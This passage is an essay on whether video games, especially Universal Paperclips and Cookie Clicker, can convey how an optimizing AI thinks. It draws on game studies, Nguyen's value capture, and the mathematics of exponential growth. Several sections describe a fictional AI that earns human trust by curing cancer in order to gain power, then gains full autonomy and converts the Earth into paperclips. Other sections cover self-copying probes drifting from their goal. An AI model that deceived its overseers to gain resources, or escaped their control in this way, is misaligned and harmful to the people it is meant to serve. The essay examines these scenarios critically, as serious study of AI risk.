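Sicart complained that supporters of procedural rhetoric had little data on players. In *The Psychological Reality of Procedural Rhetoric*, Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin (2019) report what they believe was the first psychological test of procedural rhetoric. They had 43 psychology students play three short games and asked after each whether it made an argument and, if so, what the argument was. About 90% found an argument in *September 12th*, a simulation of bombing terrorists that opens with some explanatory text. The figure was 60% for *LIM*, which is abstract and has almost no text, and 5% for *Threes JS*, a number puzzle that the researchers included as a control.

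The students had more trouble saying what the argument was. In *LIM* the player steers a multicoloured block through a maze full of other blocks, which may turn hostile and push it around. Holding down a key makes the block resemble the others, but the player then sees less of the maze, and the block slows down and eventually stops. Critics read the game as about the strain of hiding who you are, particularly for queer people. Yet 44% of the students' answers mentioned that conforming is necessary or beneficial, and only 16% said that the game encourages individuality. Anderson and colleagues call the reading in favour of conforming almost the exact opposite of the intended one.

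But the students had understood the rules correctly. Blending in does help the player get through the maze, though the player loses something by doing it. This could be sensible advice or a complaint about how people treat outsiders, and the rules don't settle which. Critics who knew the designer's statements took it as a complaint, while many students who didn't know them took it as advice.

Players of the *McDonald's Video Game* had a similar reaction. Bogost returns to the game in a chapter of *Persuasive Gaming in Context* (2021), edited by De la Hera, Jansz and colleagues. He says that many players, especially technically minded ones who enjoy mastering games, come away lamenting how hard the executives' job is. Several of his students told him this. They had correctly understood that the business is difficult to run without corruption, but they sympathized with the people who run it.

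The same thing could happen with the dam. Under its rules, draining the village earns the most points, and a player could conclude that the machine is dangerous, or that it is efficient and the villagers were unlucky. Rules are good at showing what works for a given goal, but they don't by themselves show whether players should approve of the goal. A film-maker can push an audience towards a judgement with a close-up of a thirsty child. A game designer can do this too, but would then be persuading players with pictures rather than rules.

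The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the rules. Only *September 12th* shifted the students' attitudes in the direction its designer intended, but it differs from *LIM* in subject, appearance and amount of text. Anderson and colleagues suggest building a game for research and changing one feature at a time.

Asking people to put an argument into words may also miss some of what they have learned. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Samuel Day and Robert Goldstone in which people used a fan to control a ball on elastic bands, then managed a city's population by timing its advertisements. Both tasks had the same underlying mechanics. People needed fewer attempts at the second task when its goal matched the goal of the first, whether or not they reported noticing the resemblance. Some players of the dam game might likewise recognize an indifferent machine elsewhere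 without being able to say what the game had taught them.

Bogost's chapter is mainly about a larger disappointment. Before the American election of 2004, he predicted that by 2008 every candidate for major office would have a PlayStation-quality game setting out their policies, but they got YouTube and Facebook instead. Journalists liked the idea of a game about poverty or disease, but far fewer people played such games than talked about them. His own *Fatworld*, an elaborate simulation of the politics of nutrition, did terribly, which he blames partly on its budget and schedule. He also notes that Molleindustria's designer, Paolo Pedercini, published a long written explanation of a later game about the oil industry. If text is needed anyway, or does the job better, Bogost asks, "then why are we making games at all?"

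He doesn't abandon the theory, and his evidence doesn't require him to. It counts against his forecast that games would become a normal way of arguing in public, which is a separate matter from whether rules can express a claim. The students who pitied the executives had understood most of the claim that the *McDonald's Video Game* makes.

### Rules that argue for something false

A more serious problem is that a game runs as well on a false rule as on a true one. In 2004 the Republicans in the Illinois House of Representatives commissioned Bogost to make *Take Back Illinois*, a set of small games about their policies. In one, the player has to improve public health by sending sick citizens to clinics. If the legal limit on certain malpractice payouts stays high, doctors' insurance stays expensive, doctors leave the state, and the clinics go dark. Bogost says the player cannot win without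 lowering the limit. He denies that this brainwashes anybody, arguing that players come to understand the Republicans' position and can then reject it.

Their opponents could have commissioned the same game with one rule changed, so that lower payouts made doctors careless and patients sicker. That version would have been just as playable, and players would have found that they had to leave the limit on payouts alone, but neither version would contain any evidence about Illinois.

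Essays and novels can mislead people too, but someone who writes that high payouts drive doctors away has to make the claim openly, and a reader can ask for figures. In Bogost's game, the player raises the limit on payouts and watches the clinic close. This looks like an observation, and it happens every time the player tries it, but repetition only confirms how Bogost wrote the program. Noah Wardrip-Fruin uses the term "the SimCity effect" for the way players come to understand accurately how a simulation works internally, which is not the same as understanding a real city.

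Nelson would not count any of this against procedural rhetoric. He argues that if designers can make propaganda out of biased rules, then rules can persuade. That is a good defence of the theory, but it does not protect players from biased rules. Bogost's remedy is to teach people to play critically and to question the models in games. This would help a player notice that *Take Back Illinois* assumes a link between payouts and departing doctors, but the player would need statistics from outside the game to find out whether the link exists.

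The dam game also has a false rule. It treats water that has gone through the turbines as lost to the village, so each unit of power could kill someone. But turbines don't use water up, and a village downstream could drink what comes out of them. If the designer corrected this, the same machine, scored the same way, would earn its 200 points and harm nobody. Players might conclude from the first version that indifferent machines are deadly, and from the corrected one that they are harmless. They couldn't learn from either version how often a real machine's objective conflicts with what people need.

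## Putting the player in the optimizer's place

Someone who plays the dam game to win has to work out what the machine would do, and then do it. In an essay on the strategy game *Civilization*, which Schmalzer quotes, the media scholar Ted Friedman claims that people who play this way come to "think like a computer", responding as automatically as the machine does and no longer deliberating over each move.

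Friedman (1999), in *Semiotics of SimCity*, explains how this might happen. The player and the computer form a loop, each responding to the other's moves. In *SimCity* the player marks empty land for homes, shops or factories, and the program calculates from crime, pollution, power supply and other factors whether anyone builds there. The manual calls the player a mayor and city planner. But zoning costs far more than it would in a real city, so it feels like buying land, and for that moment the player thinks like a property developer. Friedman concludes that players identify less with any role than with a process. They know the program's logic so well that they can predict the effect of a move without thinking.

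Friedman also thinks this gives games an advantage over film. The director Sergei Eisenstein hoped to film Karl Marx's *Capital*, but Hollywood developed storytelling conventions that direct viewers towards individuals instead of abstract ideas. Friedman can easily imagine a computer game based on *Capital*.

*SimCity* is a poor example of an optimizer, though. Its players choose their own goals, such as a larger population or a better approval rating, and the program has no goal for the city. Someone who has learned to think like *SimCity* can forecast what a complicated system will do, but they haven't taken on a machine's goal. *Civilization* comes closer because players can win it. Friedman writes in a later book, *Electric Dreams* (quoted in the blog post *History@Play*), that winning means learning to predict the consequences of each move until decisions become intuitive. This doesn't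 explain why anyone would come to care about winning.

### A goal on loan

In *Games* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Marathon runners try to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there, because reaching it has little value for them unless they run. Nguyen accepts that the definition leaves out some games, such as make-believe, but thinks it describes one important kind of play very well.

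Nguyen then separates the goal of a game, which players aim at while they play, from their purpose, which is their reason for playing. For a professional poker player, the two are the same. In what Nguyen calls *striving play*, people take on the goal for the sake of the struggle. For example, Nguyen tries as hard as possible to beat an evenly matched spouse at racquetball, but would turn down free lessons because the matches would stop being fun if either of them pulled far ahead.

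Striving players have to put their purpose in playing out of mind for a while. A friend told Nguyen about a ten-year-old son who was winning at Monopoly and kept slipping his father extra cash to keep the game going. The boy never lost sight of his own enjoyment, so he wasn't really trying to win, whereas most players are. Before a new board game starts, nobody at the table cares about its green tokens. Once they read that the player with the most green tokens wins, running short can make them sweat, but an hour later they sweep all the tokens into a bag. Nguyen calls such goals *disposable ends*.

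The designer chooses the player's goal, abilities and obstacles. Nguyen therefore thinks that games can record forms of agency, meaning ways of deciding and acting, much as novels record lives their readers haven't lived. Nguyen agrees with Bogost that games can make arguments by simulating the world, but worries that critics who praise games mainly for this overlook what is unique about them.

For that hour, a player collecting green tokens fits the definition of an optimizer fairly well, except that the player refuses shortcuts. A machine whose only objective was to reach the finish line would take the taxi, and one whose objective was to collect green tokens would tip them out of the box. Human players do neither because the goal matters to them only within the rules. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has no further purpose behind its goal and would never choose a difficult way of making clips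 over an easy one. Striving play gives people practice in pursuing an arbitrary goal, but with a restraint that the machine lacks.

Other philosophers have questioned how special this kind of motivation is. Elisabeth Camp points out that people often take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for health or company. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are distinctive in how they regulate which reasons carry over between play and ordinary life. A parent playing Monopoly, for example, has a reason to bankrupt their child that would be monstrous outside the game.

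Riggle (2021), in *Comments on Thi Nguyen's Games*, asks what it means to care about something temporarily, and suspects that Nguyen has neglected an issue about imagination. If players only imagine caring about the tokens, they are doing something close to what readers of the novel *Crystal Society* do when they imagine wanting adoration. Players' sweating suggests that they do more than imagine, but horror films can make people sweat too.

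### *Universal Paperclips* as played

In Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player takes on the goal from Bostrom's thought experiment, making paperclips. Schmalzer describes the game from start to finish. It opens with a count of zero and a button marked "Make Paperclips". Each press adds one clip and uses up an inch of wire. The player sells clips to pay for more wire, sets the price, and watches a percentage called Public Demand. This resembles *Lemonade Stand* (1979), an early business game. But in *Lemonade Stand*, players get a friendly greeting and learn that they are running a stand in a small Californian town, while Lantz's players get a one-line welcome and have to work out who or what they are.

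After a hundred clicks, the player can buy machines that make clips automatically. After two thousand clips, a panel of computational resources appears, with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". This strongly suggests that the player is a computer and that somebody is deciding how much power it may have.

The main obstacle at this stage is that people will only buy so many clips. The player can launch a catchy jingle or a new slogan, but these don't help enough. Better solutions need more processing power, which humans grant as they come to trust the machine. The player earns that trust partly by curing cancer and solving global warming.

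With enough trust and processing power, the player can release the HypnoDrones, described on screen as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". The screen flashes, and the player reads in two short messages that all the Earth's resources are available for making clips and that the machine has full autonomy. The player then turns the Earth into paperclips, followed by the rest of the universe, with self-copying probes carrying out much of the conversion. Finally, the machine takes itself apart for material, leaving its memory until last, and the player makes the remaining clips by hand with the original button. The count ends at thirty septendecillion, a number with fifty-six digits.

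Nobody in the game explains what the drones do to people. Schmalzer interprets the numbers on the screen as the machine's own representation of the world, which contains only what helps it make paperclips. People appear as Public Demand while the machine needs customers, and as Trust while it needs their permission. When it needs neither, they don't appear. In the dam game, the designer expressed indifference by leaving the villagers out of the score, but players could still watch the village shrink. Lantz leaves people out of the display too, so players can't check whether anyone is still alive.

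This would be difficult to copy in a film, which has to show something on screen. *The New Yorker*'s *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019), as quoted by a reader on LessWrong, describes a film script that Alberto Roldán was adapting from the game. It would be "much more explicitly peopled", with characters based on very rich technology founders who take the machine's gifts and don't question where they come from. That could make a good film about why people would trust such a machine, but it would bring back the people Lantz left out. A novelist could restrict a narrator to the same few numbers, but only for a short stretch.

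### Trust and computing power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued that machines with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources. Players of *Universal Paperclips* act out one version of this argument. They need wire to make clips, money to buy wire, and customers to bring in money. Attracting customers takes computing power, which people grant only to a machine they trust. Each of these needs becomes the player's main concern for a time, and a player short of trust may hardly look at the number of clips.

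The player uses computing resources to cure cancer and gets trust in return. The rules don't reward the cure itself. If Lantz had labelled the same project as an atrocity that the public approved of, the player would have had just as much reason to complete it. People in the game's world would see a generous machine, while the player knows that the cure is a way to gain trust.

Even so, the player reasons differently from Bostrom's machine. First-time players don't know about the drones when they cure cancer, so they aren't planning to betray anyone. They choose the cure because it is useful and they have the resources for it. A superintelligence would presumably see much further ahead. Only someone replaying the game cures cancer *in order to* release the drones, so a replay comes closer to the machine's reasoning than a first playthrough.

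Players of *Universal Paperclips* also don't have to invent the plan. In the imagined HAL game, a player has to notice that killing the crew would protect the score. In *Universal Paperclips*, Lantz has already worked out the plan, and the HypnoDrones appear as a project that players can select once they have enough resources. Players do optimize on a smaller scale when they adjust the price of clips or divide new computing capacity between processors and memory. But the game shows how the steps of a takeover depend on one another much better than it shows how an optimizer would find them. Branwen's story about Clippy also lays out such a chain of steps.

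### Compulsion and habit

Lantz applied his remark about being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal" to "really any game", though especially addictive ones. To support the idea, Schmalzer cites the *machine zone*, a term Natasha Dow Schüll recorded among slot machine players for a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade. *Universal Paperclips* is an incremental game, in which the player spends a growing number to make it grow faster. Schmalzer thinks such games produce a similar trance because the numbers never stop rising and the player has less and less to do. Reviewers at Forbes and The Verge both called *Universal Paperclips* addictive.

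The comparison with slot machines fits poorly with the claim that play reveals what optimizing is like. A gambler trying to maximize their money would stop playing, but those in the machine zone often stay until their money is gone. They seem to want the rhythm of playing more than the winnings.

Bogost's *Cow Clicker* (2010) suggests that a goal may have little to do with why players feel compelled to keep playing. Bogost made it to ridicule Facebook games. The player gets a cow and can click on it once every six hours, and each click only adds to the player's click count. To Bogost's surprise, the game attracted more than 50,000 players in its first few months, and many played without irony. They had almost nothing to optimize, except perhaps how promptly they returned to click. If people can feel compelled by *Cow Clicker*, then feeling compelled by *Universal Paperclips* is weak evidence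 that they have experienced optimization, since both feelings could come from habit.

A small change to the game could distinguish between the two explanations. Halfway through, pressing "Make Paperclips" could begin to slow down the automatic machines, so that each press lost more clips than it made, with the loss shown clearly on the screen. Players pressing out of habit would probably continue for a while, while those trying to maximize clips would stop as soon as they noticed.

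Players also keep their ordinary values. Someone who releases the HypnoDrones without hesitating probably does so because they know the button hurts nobody, rather than because they have become as indifferent to humanity as an optimizer. They may still feel guilty. Their willingness to press the button would be better evidence of how strongly the goal motivates them if they gave up something real by pressing it, such as money promised to a charity.

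Players can also quit. A player called to dinner can close the browser and give up trillions of clips. Nguyen's theory predicts this, because the goal was disposable from the start. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous largely because its goal outranks everything else and it won't give that goal up. Players learn both facts about the machine from the fiction, not from their own motives.

Schmalzer concedes that the interface separates the player from the machine, and a better design could not remove it. Schmalzer cites Stephanie Boluk and Patrick LeMieux, who tried to imagine a game that had no interface and was completely indifferent to its player, and concluded that such a game could not have a user. For Schmalzer, *Universal Paperclips* is therefore more about the connection between people and computers than about the inside of an alien mind.

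### When the goal outlasts the game

People can't always drop a goal as easily as they close a browser. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

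Nguyen calls this *value capture* and defines it by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of those values, usually a simplified one and often a number.
3. They adopt that version as it stands, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied *US News and World Report*'s law school rankings. Before the rankings existed, applicants often had to think about what kind of legal education and career they wanted, because schools pursued different missions. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that they should get into the highest-ranked school they could.

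People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether their body feels any better, and abandon the count if it doesn't. They are treating the count as a proxy and checking it against a fuller idea of health. Capture can be hard to notice in oneself. Nguyen imagines an academic who still sincerely claims to care about truth but judges every article by its citations.

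These cases resemble misalignment more closely than the green tokens do, because the people involved don't give up the goal afterwards. *Précis of Games* explains that narrow goals do little harm in striving play because they are temporary. When employers or schools add points and levels to real activities, they tempt people to narrow the goals they live by. Nguyen also fears that games teach players to expect clear values everywhere, and advises readers not to worry about games creating serial killers but to "worry about them creating Wall Street bankers". This is a conjecture, and play could also have the opposite effect. Nguyen suggests that players who step back after a game and ask whether it was worth playing are practising reflection that could protect them from capture.

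Other writers have since connected the idea with AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that once a proxy becomes the core objective, people maximize it "just like AI agents optimizing a utility function". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI and institutions through "thick models of value", cites Nguyen's chapter on value capture. White's *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* is about recommender systems and targeted advertising, which use AI to hold people's attention and build profiles of them. In *Dude, Value Capture*, the blogger tjwilson credits Nguyen's newer book, *The Score*, with a new way of looking at education.

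The parallel between captured people and misaligned machines is useful, but only the people have earlier values to return to. The couple with the Fitbits presumably wanted to be healthy and to enjoy their holiday, and a friend could remind them of that. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block never had the goal of stacking blocks, so its reward did not displace a richer value. People who reason from their own experience of value capture might therefore wrongly expect a misaligned machine to correct itself.

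### Power over the machine

Playing as a machine can also flatter the player. In *Playing intelligence*, Hennig (2020) argues that representations of AI in games either support fantasies of self-empowerment or emphasize how much the medium determines what the player does.

*Universal Paperclips* seems to give players great power while limiting their choices. They start with a single clip and end up turning the whole universe into clips, which is about as much power as a game can offer, but they get there by buying upgrades from a list that Lantz wrote. Somebody who mainly notices the power could come away thinking of a superintelligence as a very strong tool controlled by a sensible person, whereas Bostrom warns that no sensible person would be in control.

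*Eliza* (2019) puts much more weight on the player's limits. Hagemann (2024), in *Entre tradition narrative et innovations technologiques*, describes the player's role as Evelyn, who works as the human face of a counselling program and is supposed to click on whatever replies it selects. A client named Darren says that everything around him feels like a simulation and asks to speak to a real person. The program then supplies lines that make him believe Evelyn has left the script. The player speaks for the program without having its goal or doing its reasoning, so *Eliza* may be better at conveying what it is like to work for an automated system than to be one.

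If Sonia Fizek is right, most games tend to flatter the player. According to Hagemann's summary, she argues that AI in games is there to make their worlds responsive and surprising, while the human is normally meant to direct them.

Playing as a robot doesn't by itself give the player a machine's motives. Lamerichs (2021), in *Robots, Androids, and Deities*, writes that games have shown players what it is like to "embody an AI and act like one". One of Lamerichs's examples is *Machinarium* (2009), whose robot hero solves puzzles by stretching his neck or swapping his arms. But he is trying to rescue the robot he loves, so the player controls a machine whose motive is human.

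Outside the fiction, the player may be the target of optimization. Hagemann explains that developers can use data from many players to predict how a particular person will play, and could have software build levels to suit that person. Schmalzer notes that many mobile games keep raising their targets, which makes it increasingly tempting to pay for progress. *Are You Being Played?* (2025), an article in the journal *Games and Culture*, treats video games as a way of thinking about AI ethics and the politics of data, including surveillance and control by algorithms.

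A studio that automatically adjusts a game to increase spending is running an optimizer, and the players are part of what it acts on. Someone playing such a game on a phone may feel like the machine that makes the paperclips, but to the studio's software they are closer to one of the customers represented by the Public Demand percentage.

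## What incremental games teach about growth

The designer Alexander King, writing in Tuts+'s *Numbers Getting Bigger*, gives incremental games such as *Universal Paperclips* three features:

1. They have at least one currency or number.
2. It increases at a set rate, with little or no effort from the player.
3. The player can spend it to make it increase faster.

Tyler Glaiel's *Number* (2013) has these features and almost nothing else. A number rises by 0.1 a second, and the player spends it to make it rise faster. Schmalzer points out that much of the play in this genre is waiting. A film or novel could skip the wait, but the player has to sit through it or come back the next day. Players therefore learn how long each stage of growth takes, which could be useful if the growth resembles that of a real machine.

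### The price of a cursor

Most incremental games sell *generators*, which add to the number automatically. Designers usually price the nth generator of a given type at c·r^(n−1), where c is the price of the first and r is a factor greater than 1. Each produces the same amount per second, p, so n of them produce n·p. Tuts+ reports that *Clicker Heroes* uses a factor of 1.07 for all its heroes and that *AdVenture Capitalist* uses factors between 1.07 and 1.15.

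In *Cookie Clicker* (2013), where players collect cookies, the price of a generator is multiplied by 1.15 each time the player buys one. According to the Cookie Clicker Wiki, the cheapest generator, a cursor, initially costs 15 cookies and makes 0.1 cookies a second, so the first cursor repays its price in 150 seconds. The fiftieth costs 15 × 1.15^49, or about 14,100 cookies, but makes no more than the first, so it takes about 39 hours to repay its price.

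Suppose a player starts with one cursor, never clicks again and spends every cookie on more cursors. The table compares how long buying the cursors takes under the game's rule and under a rule that keeps the price at 15 cookies.

| Cursors owned | Price rises 15% each time | Price stays at 15 cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 30 | 58 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 7.5 hours | 11 minutes |
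| 100 | 148 days | 13 minutes |

Under the game's rule, each new cursor eventually takes nearly 15% longer to get than the one before. So the number of cursors and the production rate rise only about as fast as the logarithm of the time played. Once the player has fifty cursors, playing for ten times as long adds fewer than twenty more.

If the price stays at 15, production grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in equal stretches of time. Each purchase would add the same amount to income, but the purchases would come faster and faster. Tuts+ overlooks this acceleration when it warns that a fixed price would soon bore players because income would climb at a steady pace. After an hour the player would own nearly fifteen billion cursors, compared with thirty under the real rule.

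In games between these extremes, generators make other generators. A post by the designer Anthony Pecorella at Kongregate, a games website, lists growth "based on derivatives" among the genre's variants. If a farm made cursors at a steady rate and each cursor made cookies at a steady rate, the total number of cookies would grow with the square of the time. A longer chain would raise the exponent, but no chain of fixed length would match exponential growth.

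### Tiers, multipliers and resets

A game that sells more types of generator delays the slowdown in growth but does not prevent it. In *Cookie Clicker* (2018), a mathematical analysis of the game of that name, Demaine, Ito and colleagues found that with any fixed list of generators, the best strategy's production rate grows only with the logarithm of the target number of cookies. Tuts+ plots an efficient player's income in *Cookie Clicker* and *AdVenture Capitalist*, ignoring upgrades. In both games, income rises steeply for the first eight to ten hours, then flattens as the new buildings run out.

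Designers can start the number climbing again in several ways, such as adding new tiers. *Cookie Clicker* now has twenty types of building, the last called "You", which costs 540 septillion cookies. At its basic output, the first "You" would take 33,575 years to repay its price. Multipliers shorten that time. The Cookie Clicker Wiki lists fifteen upgrades that each double the output of "You", and together they would cut the 33,575 years to about one. Many games also let players reset, giving up their buildings for a permanent bonus that lets them climb the same curve faster.

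Players thus experience a series of explosions, but each depends on something new the designer has put in the shop. Someone who applied this pattern to machines might expect any rapid growth to stall until somebody supplied the next breakthrough. That could be true of some machines, but *Cookie Clicker* is no evidence for it. Tuts+ infers from the popularity of factors between 1.07 and 1.15 that they produce satisfying curves. That is a reason to use them in a game, but it has no bearing on how fast a real machine would grow.

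### How much planning the game requires

Players still have to decide what to buy first. In an example from Tuts+, a player earns 5 a second and wants two upgrades. Upgrade A costs 20 and adds 1 a second, while B costs 100 and adds 10. Buying both takes 20.7 seconds if A comes first and 21.3 if B does. B gives more output for its price, but A is cheap enough to help pay for B.

Demaine and colleagues turn this comparison into a general score. They divide an item's price by the output it adds, divide the price again by the player's current output, and add the two results. The item with the lower score should be bought first, so A, which scores 24, comes before B, which scores 30. A *greedy* player, who always buys the item with the lowest score, does not always find the fastest route, but the ratio between that player's time and the best possible time approaches 1 as the target number of cookies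 grows.

Finding the best route can be much harder. Demaine and colleagues prove that reaching a given production rate as quickly as possible is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Their proof uses one of these problems, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. In their imagined shop, each item's price and output are proportional to a number on the list, and second copies cost too much to be worth buying. Reaching the target rate in time then requires buying items whose numbers add up to exactly half the list's total.

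For the more familiar goal of collecting a certain number of cookies, finding the fastest strategy has been proved NP-hard when players start with some cookies, but this is only conjectured when they start with none. These results concern the worst lists of items anyone could devise, so they don't mean that ordinary players struggle.

Better planning is supposed to be part of a superintelligence's advantage, but it helps little in *Cookie Clicker*. In a long game, a machine that looked a million moves ahead would barely beat a human using a greedy strategy.

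The mathematics reveals more about when an optimizer should stop investing. A player with a target should buy generators as soon as they can afford them, then stop buying and wait. Demaine and colleagues' exact rule for a single type of generator is to buy another only if M/y ≥ 1 + G/x, where M is the target, y the generator's current price, G the current production rate and x the output it adds. A player who makes one cookie a second by clicking, and can buy only cursors, should buy 9 to reach a thousand cookies, 51 to reach a million and 96 to reach a billion.

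The higher the target, the more machinery is worth building first. *Cookie Clicker* has no final target, so under this rule its players never have a reason to stop building. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is in nearly the same position, since it would have a reason to stop expanding only when there was nothing left to expand into. A player who puts off enjoying their cookies to buy another factory is following the same reasoning, and doesn't need to want power to do so.

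### Copies that make copies

A cursor makes cookies, but the player has to spend them to get another cursor. In the last stage of *Universal Paperclips*, the player launches probes that make more probes. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, each new probe costs 100 quadrillion clips, however many probes the player already has. The cost of a factory also stops rising. When the player builds factories in the second stage, the first costs 100 million clips and the seventh about 15 trillion, but the probes build every factory for 100 million. With the probes, the game moves from the middle column of the cursor table to the right-hand one.

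Some probes succumb to dust and radiation, and others to *value drift*, meaning that they stop sharing the player's goal. A simplified model of the swarm is

dN/dt = (b − d)·N

where N is the number of probes, dN/dt is how fast that number changes, b is the number of copies each probe makes per hour, and d is the fraction of probes lost per hour. It leaves out the supply of clips, which can hold copying back.

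The outcome depends on the difference between the copying rate, b, and the loss rate, d. If each probe makes a tenth of a copy per hour and the swarm loses 9% of its members per hour, it doubles about every 69 hours. If losses rise to 11%, it halves in the same time. Players encounter this threshold when they divide a limited number of points among the probes' abilities. The Universal Paperclips Wiki recommends six points for resisting hazards and at least four for copying, and warns that with fewer than ten points the swarm gradually dies off unless the player keeps launching more probes.

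Above the threshold, growth can look harmless for a long time. If a swarm starts with one probe and doubles every hour, it has about a thousand probes after ten hours, a million after twenty and more than a billion after thirty. Somebody who inspected it after twenty hours would see less than a thousandth of the final swarm, half of which would appear in the last hour.

Value drift makes this stage unusual among stories about dangerous machines. The player's machine is already misaligned with humanity, and now its own copies are becoming misaligned with it. Giving the probes more points makes them more capable but also increases the risk of drift, so the player has a reason to limit how capable they become. However, the game represents drift mainly as another source of losses. A player learns that misaligned copies can be costly, and that a fast-growing swarm can absorb the cost, but not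 how a copy comes to have a different goal. (The drifted probes eventually fight back, which raises the separate matter of rivalry between growing powers.)

No real swarm could double for ever. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, note that exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops or levels off into an S-shaped curve, as when a virus runs out of people to infect. In *Universal Paperclips* the limit is the amount of matter in the universe, so growth slows too late to help anyone on Earth.

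### Turning one product into the next

The probes need clips, and the clips need matter. The Universal Paperclips Wiki sets out the chain that the player builds in the second stage:

- Harvester drones turn "Available Matter" into "Acquired Matter".
- Wire drones turn acquired matter into wire.
- Factories turn wire into clips.
- The player spends clips on more drones, factories and solar farms.

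Each step uses the previous step's product as its raw material, and the last step feeds the first. In the opening stage, clips are goods for sale. Once the player has a technique for building machinery out of clips, the game also counts them as construction material, even those that customers have already bought. An unbalanced chain wastes capacity, because extra factories are useless without wire and all the machines slow down if the solar farms can't supply enough power.

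At the start of this stage, the available matter is six octillion grams, roughly the mass of the Earth. The figure therefore includes the oceans, the cities and everyone in them, and the game gives the player no way to spare a city.

A player who runs short of matter with half their factories idle will probably start looking for more, and so adopts the goal that makes the machine dangerous. A film could show a city dissolving into wire more vividly, and a novelist could describe the same chain of events in a paragraph, but neither puts the audience in the position of needing more matter.

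### Why people underestimate exponential growth

The best-known story about exponential growth is much older than video games. In a legend that Teichman and Zamir retell, a ruler offers the inventor of chess any reward he likes. The inventor asks for one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The ruler reproaches him for asking so little, then discovers that the total, more than 18 quintillion grains, exceeds all the wheat in the world.

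Psychologists call the ruler's mistake *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir describe a 1975 study in which William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an air pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants had to predict the figure five years later, which would be about 22,000 if the pattern continued. Ninety percent of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

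Neither education nor knowing about the bias removes it. In March 2020, when newspapers were full of warnings about the spread of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested 227 people for *Intuition and exponential growth*. Almost all were students at Swiss universities, and students of science and mathematics were excluded. Participants read that 974 people in a country had a disease, and estimated without a calculator how many would have it in 30 days. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same speed.

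The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among those who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. Most participants in both groups guessed too low, and most also believed that the others had guessed too low.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The answer was about 986,000, but the median estimate was 8,600 when the question gave growth rates and 82,000 when it gave the equivalent doubling times. For most participants, this error was larger than their mistakes on the separate growth questions would explain. People with this bias would underestimate the growth of a swarm of self-copying machines, and would probably underestimate even more how much it would help to slow the copying modestly.

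Games could easily make growth clearer by showing doubling times. *Cookie Clicker*'s prices rise by 15% per building, which means little to most people. The Cookie Clicker Wiki explains that the price doubles about every five buildings and goes up a thousandfold every fifty. A designer could show the doubling time of the probe swarm on the screen.

### Can practice correct the bias?

Corrections can work, at least while people are receiving them. For *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020) recruited 700 people in India through an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants saw case numbers from an unnamed country (the United States) for day 0 (338), day 5 (1,312) and day 10 (4,661). They then predicted the number for day 35, which was 556,676, and anyone who came within 5% received a bonus.

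Banerjee and Majumdar randomly assigned people to different forecasting methods. Those who jumped straight to day 35 predicted 33,325 on average, and those who forecast every fifth day up to it predicted 118,844. Two more groups also forecast every fifth day but saw the true number after each attempt, either in figures or on a graph. They averaged 495,668 and 500,233. A final group, who received a range from a statistical model before each forecast, averaged 480,460.

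These are large improvements, but the groups that received feedback had an easier final task. By the time they forecast day 35, they had seen the real number for day 30, while the others had seen nothing later than day 10. The experiment shows that frequent correction keeps forecasts close to an exponential curve, but testing whether people learned to foresee such a curve by themselves would require a new problem without feedback.

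None of these experiments used an incremental game, so they leave open whether playing one reduces the bias. It might, because a game constantly shows players how their number is growing. But it seldom asks them to predict that growth first, so they can't find out how far they would have underestimated it. In the probe stage, a designer could ask players to predict how many probes they will have when they return, then show them the error when they reopen the game.

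Most incremental games would also give players practice with the wrong growth curve. In *Cookie Clicker*, prices grow exponentially while production repeatedly levels off. After a hundred hours, a player may be very good at estimating what fifty more cursors will cost and still expect a swarm of self-copying machines to slow down as the cursors did.

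## Snowballing, escalation and runaway advantage

*Cookie Clicker* has no opponents, so a player loses nothing by reaching a billion cookies a week late. But in a race between companies or countries, one that grows faster may be able to shut out the others. Games with more than one side can therefore portray a danger that doesn't depend on a machine's goals. People who know that a machine is risky may build it anyway because they fear that somebody else will build it first.

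### Feedback loops

Designers borrow the term *feedback* from engineering, where it means that a system's output returns to it as input. A thermostat uses *negative feedback* when it turns on the air conditioning in a room that is too hot, which brings the temperature back down. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it cooled the room only when the room was already cold, the temperature would keep falling, which is *positive feedback*.

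*Games as Cybernetic Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Rules of Play*, uses the thermostat to introduce two versions of basketball that the designer Marc LeBlanc invented for a 1999 talk. In the negative-feedback version, a team puts an extra player on the court for every five points it is behind, so scores stay close. In the positive-feedback version, the team that is ahead gets the extra players, which helps it score more and add still more players, until it overwhelms the five on the other side.

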